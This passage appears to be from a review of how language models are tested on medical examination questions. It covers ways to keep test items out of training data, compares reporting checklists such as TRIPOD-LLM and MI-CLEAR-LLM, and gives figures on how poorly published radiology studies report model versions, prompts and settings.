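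Delaying the release of questions keeps them new to any model trained before the release date, but until then nobody outside the team can check the questions or the marking. After release, the questions are as exposed as any others. The examining body decides when to release the questions from a national examination, so a researcher's own delay does little once they are online. Delay is more useful for newly written questions, and the team can publish a hash of them at the start to show that it did not alter them after seeing the results.

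Encrypting the file and putting the password in a note beside it stops a simple crawler from reading the text. A person can still open the file and post the contents elsewhere, and a company that wants the questions can open it too. Encryption therefore protects only against accidental collection. The case for it rests more on this reasoning than on any measured drop in leakage.

A marker string is a long random code that researchers put in every file of a test. Developers can search for it and exclude those files from training, and outsiders can check whether a model can recite it. It fails if a developer does not filter for it or if someone copies a question without the code. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report states that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests whose files contain such a marker, got into the training data by mistake.

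Private test sets offer stronger protection, but researchers might not use them. Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from MedMCQA's public validation portion, partly to compare their results with an earlier study that had done the same. Keeping MedMCQA's test answers private does not protect those scores. Testing a closed model also requires sending the questions, even private ones, through a company's servers.

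*MedPhysBench* keeps its test questions private but publishes the program that generates them. The program turns a number, called a seed, into a question and its answer. The seeds for the main test are secret, but anyone can run the program with other seeds to see what the questions are like and check that the answers are right. A separate test of one common calculation error uses public seeds, so readers can regenerate all 100 items. The method suits calculations whose numbers can be changed. It would be much harder to generate sound questions about how to respond to a dying patient. A company could also still train a model on thousands of generated examples.

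Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend combining a private set of questions, new questions on a fixed schedule, and separate scores for questions released after each model's training cutoff. Outsiders could then check older questions while newer ones remained useful for testing. Somebody would have to pay for new questions every year, unless an examining body already writes them.

### What medical reporting guidelines require

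Medical researchers now have several checklists for studies of language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Park and colleagues' checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is narrower and concentrates on how researchers choose, reach and question a model. The two lists differ most on repeated runs and leakage:

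| Subject | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, version and last date of training | Name, developer and version, with the minor version if possible; training cutoff if known |
| Dates | Date of the run for closed models; dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing | Dates of access and of the queries for closed models |
| Repeated runs | Settings such as seed and temperature; consistency of outputs where relevant | Settings, number of attempts, how the researchers combined the answers, and how consistent these were |
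| Leakage | No separate item, though the dates help readers judge the risk | Any overlap between test and training data; web addresses of online test data and the model's possible earlier exposure to it |

Both lists allow for details that developers of closed models keep secret. TRIPOD-LLM allows researchers to state that a developer has not provided the information, and under MI-CLEAR-LLM they are expected to report the training cutoff only when it is known. A study can therefore satisfy an item without giving readers the information they need to identify the model or judge the risk of leakage.

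A third guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence, so it may not apply to an examination study. In a completed *CHART Checklist*, the first item on the model calls for its name, version identifier and release date. Another completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, records 450 chat sessions with five chatbots between 12 and 18 June 2025, and the town where the researchers worked. But it lists Copilot as "version not specified" and another model only as "ChatGPT-4o". Park and colleagues point out that a chat product labelled "gpt-4o" could run any of three snapshots. The query dates narrow the possibilities but don't identify the snapshot.

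### How often published studies comply

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology studies published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but most left out details that a reader would need to repeat the test:

| Detail reported | All 246 studies | Before 25 July 2024 | From 25 July 2024 |
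|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |

The share of studies that mentioned temperature or similar settings is 16.7% in the abstract and 13.8% in the main text. The count of 41 studies in the results table supports the higher figure. Of the 51 studies that repeated their queries, only 28 analysed how consistent the answers were.

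The dividing date is the day TRIPOD-LLM appeared online. Of these changes, only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The later group covers only about five months, and many of its studies were probably complete before the checklist came out, so the guidelines haven't necessarily failed. The results do show that radiology researchers reported their methods poorly in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The figures may differ for licensing examinations, although Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the 45 examination studies in their review gave no exact test dates.

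Smaller reviews in other fields found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they seldom reported sharing code or taking steps to make their results reproducible. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* published its full prompts, and only one referred to a guideline for language-model research.

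*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026), published in February, is another consensus checklist. More checklists will not help much if authors fill them in from memory after the test. A program that sends questions through an API can record the model name, settings, prompt, time and number of attempts as it runs. With a chat product, the researcher has to record most of this by hand, and the exact version may not be visible.
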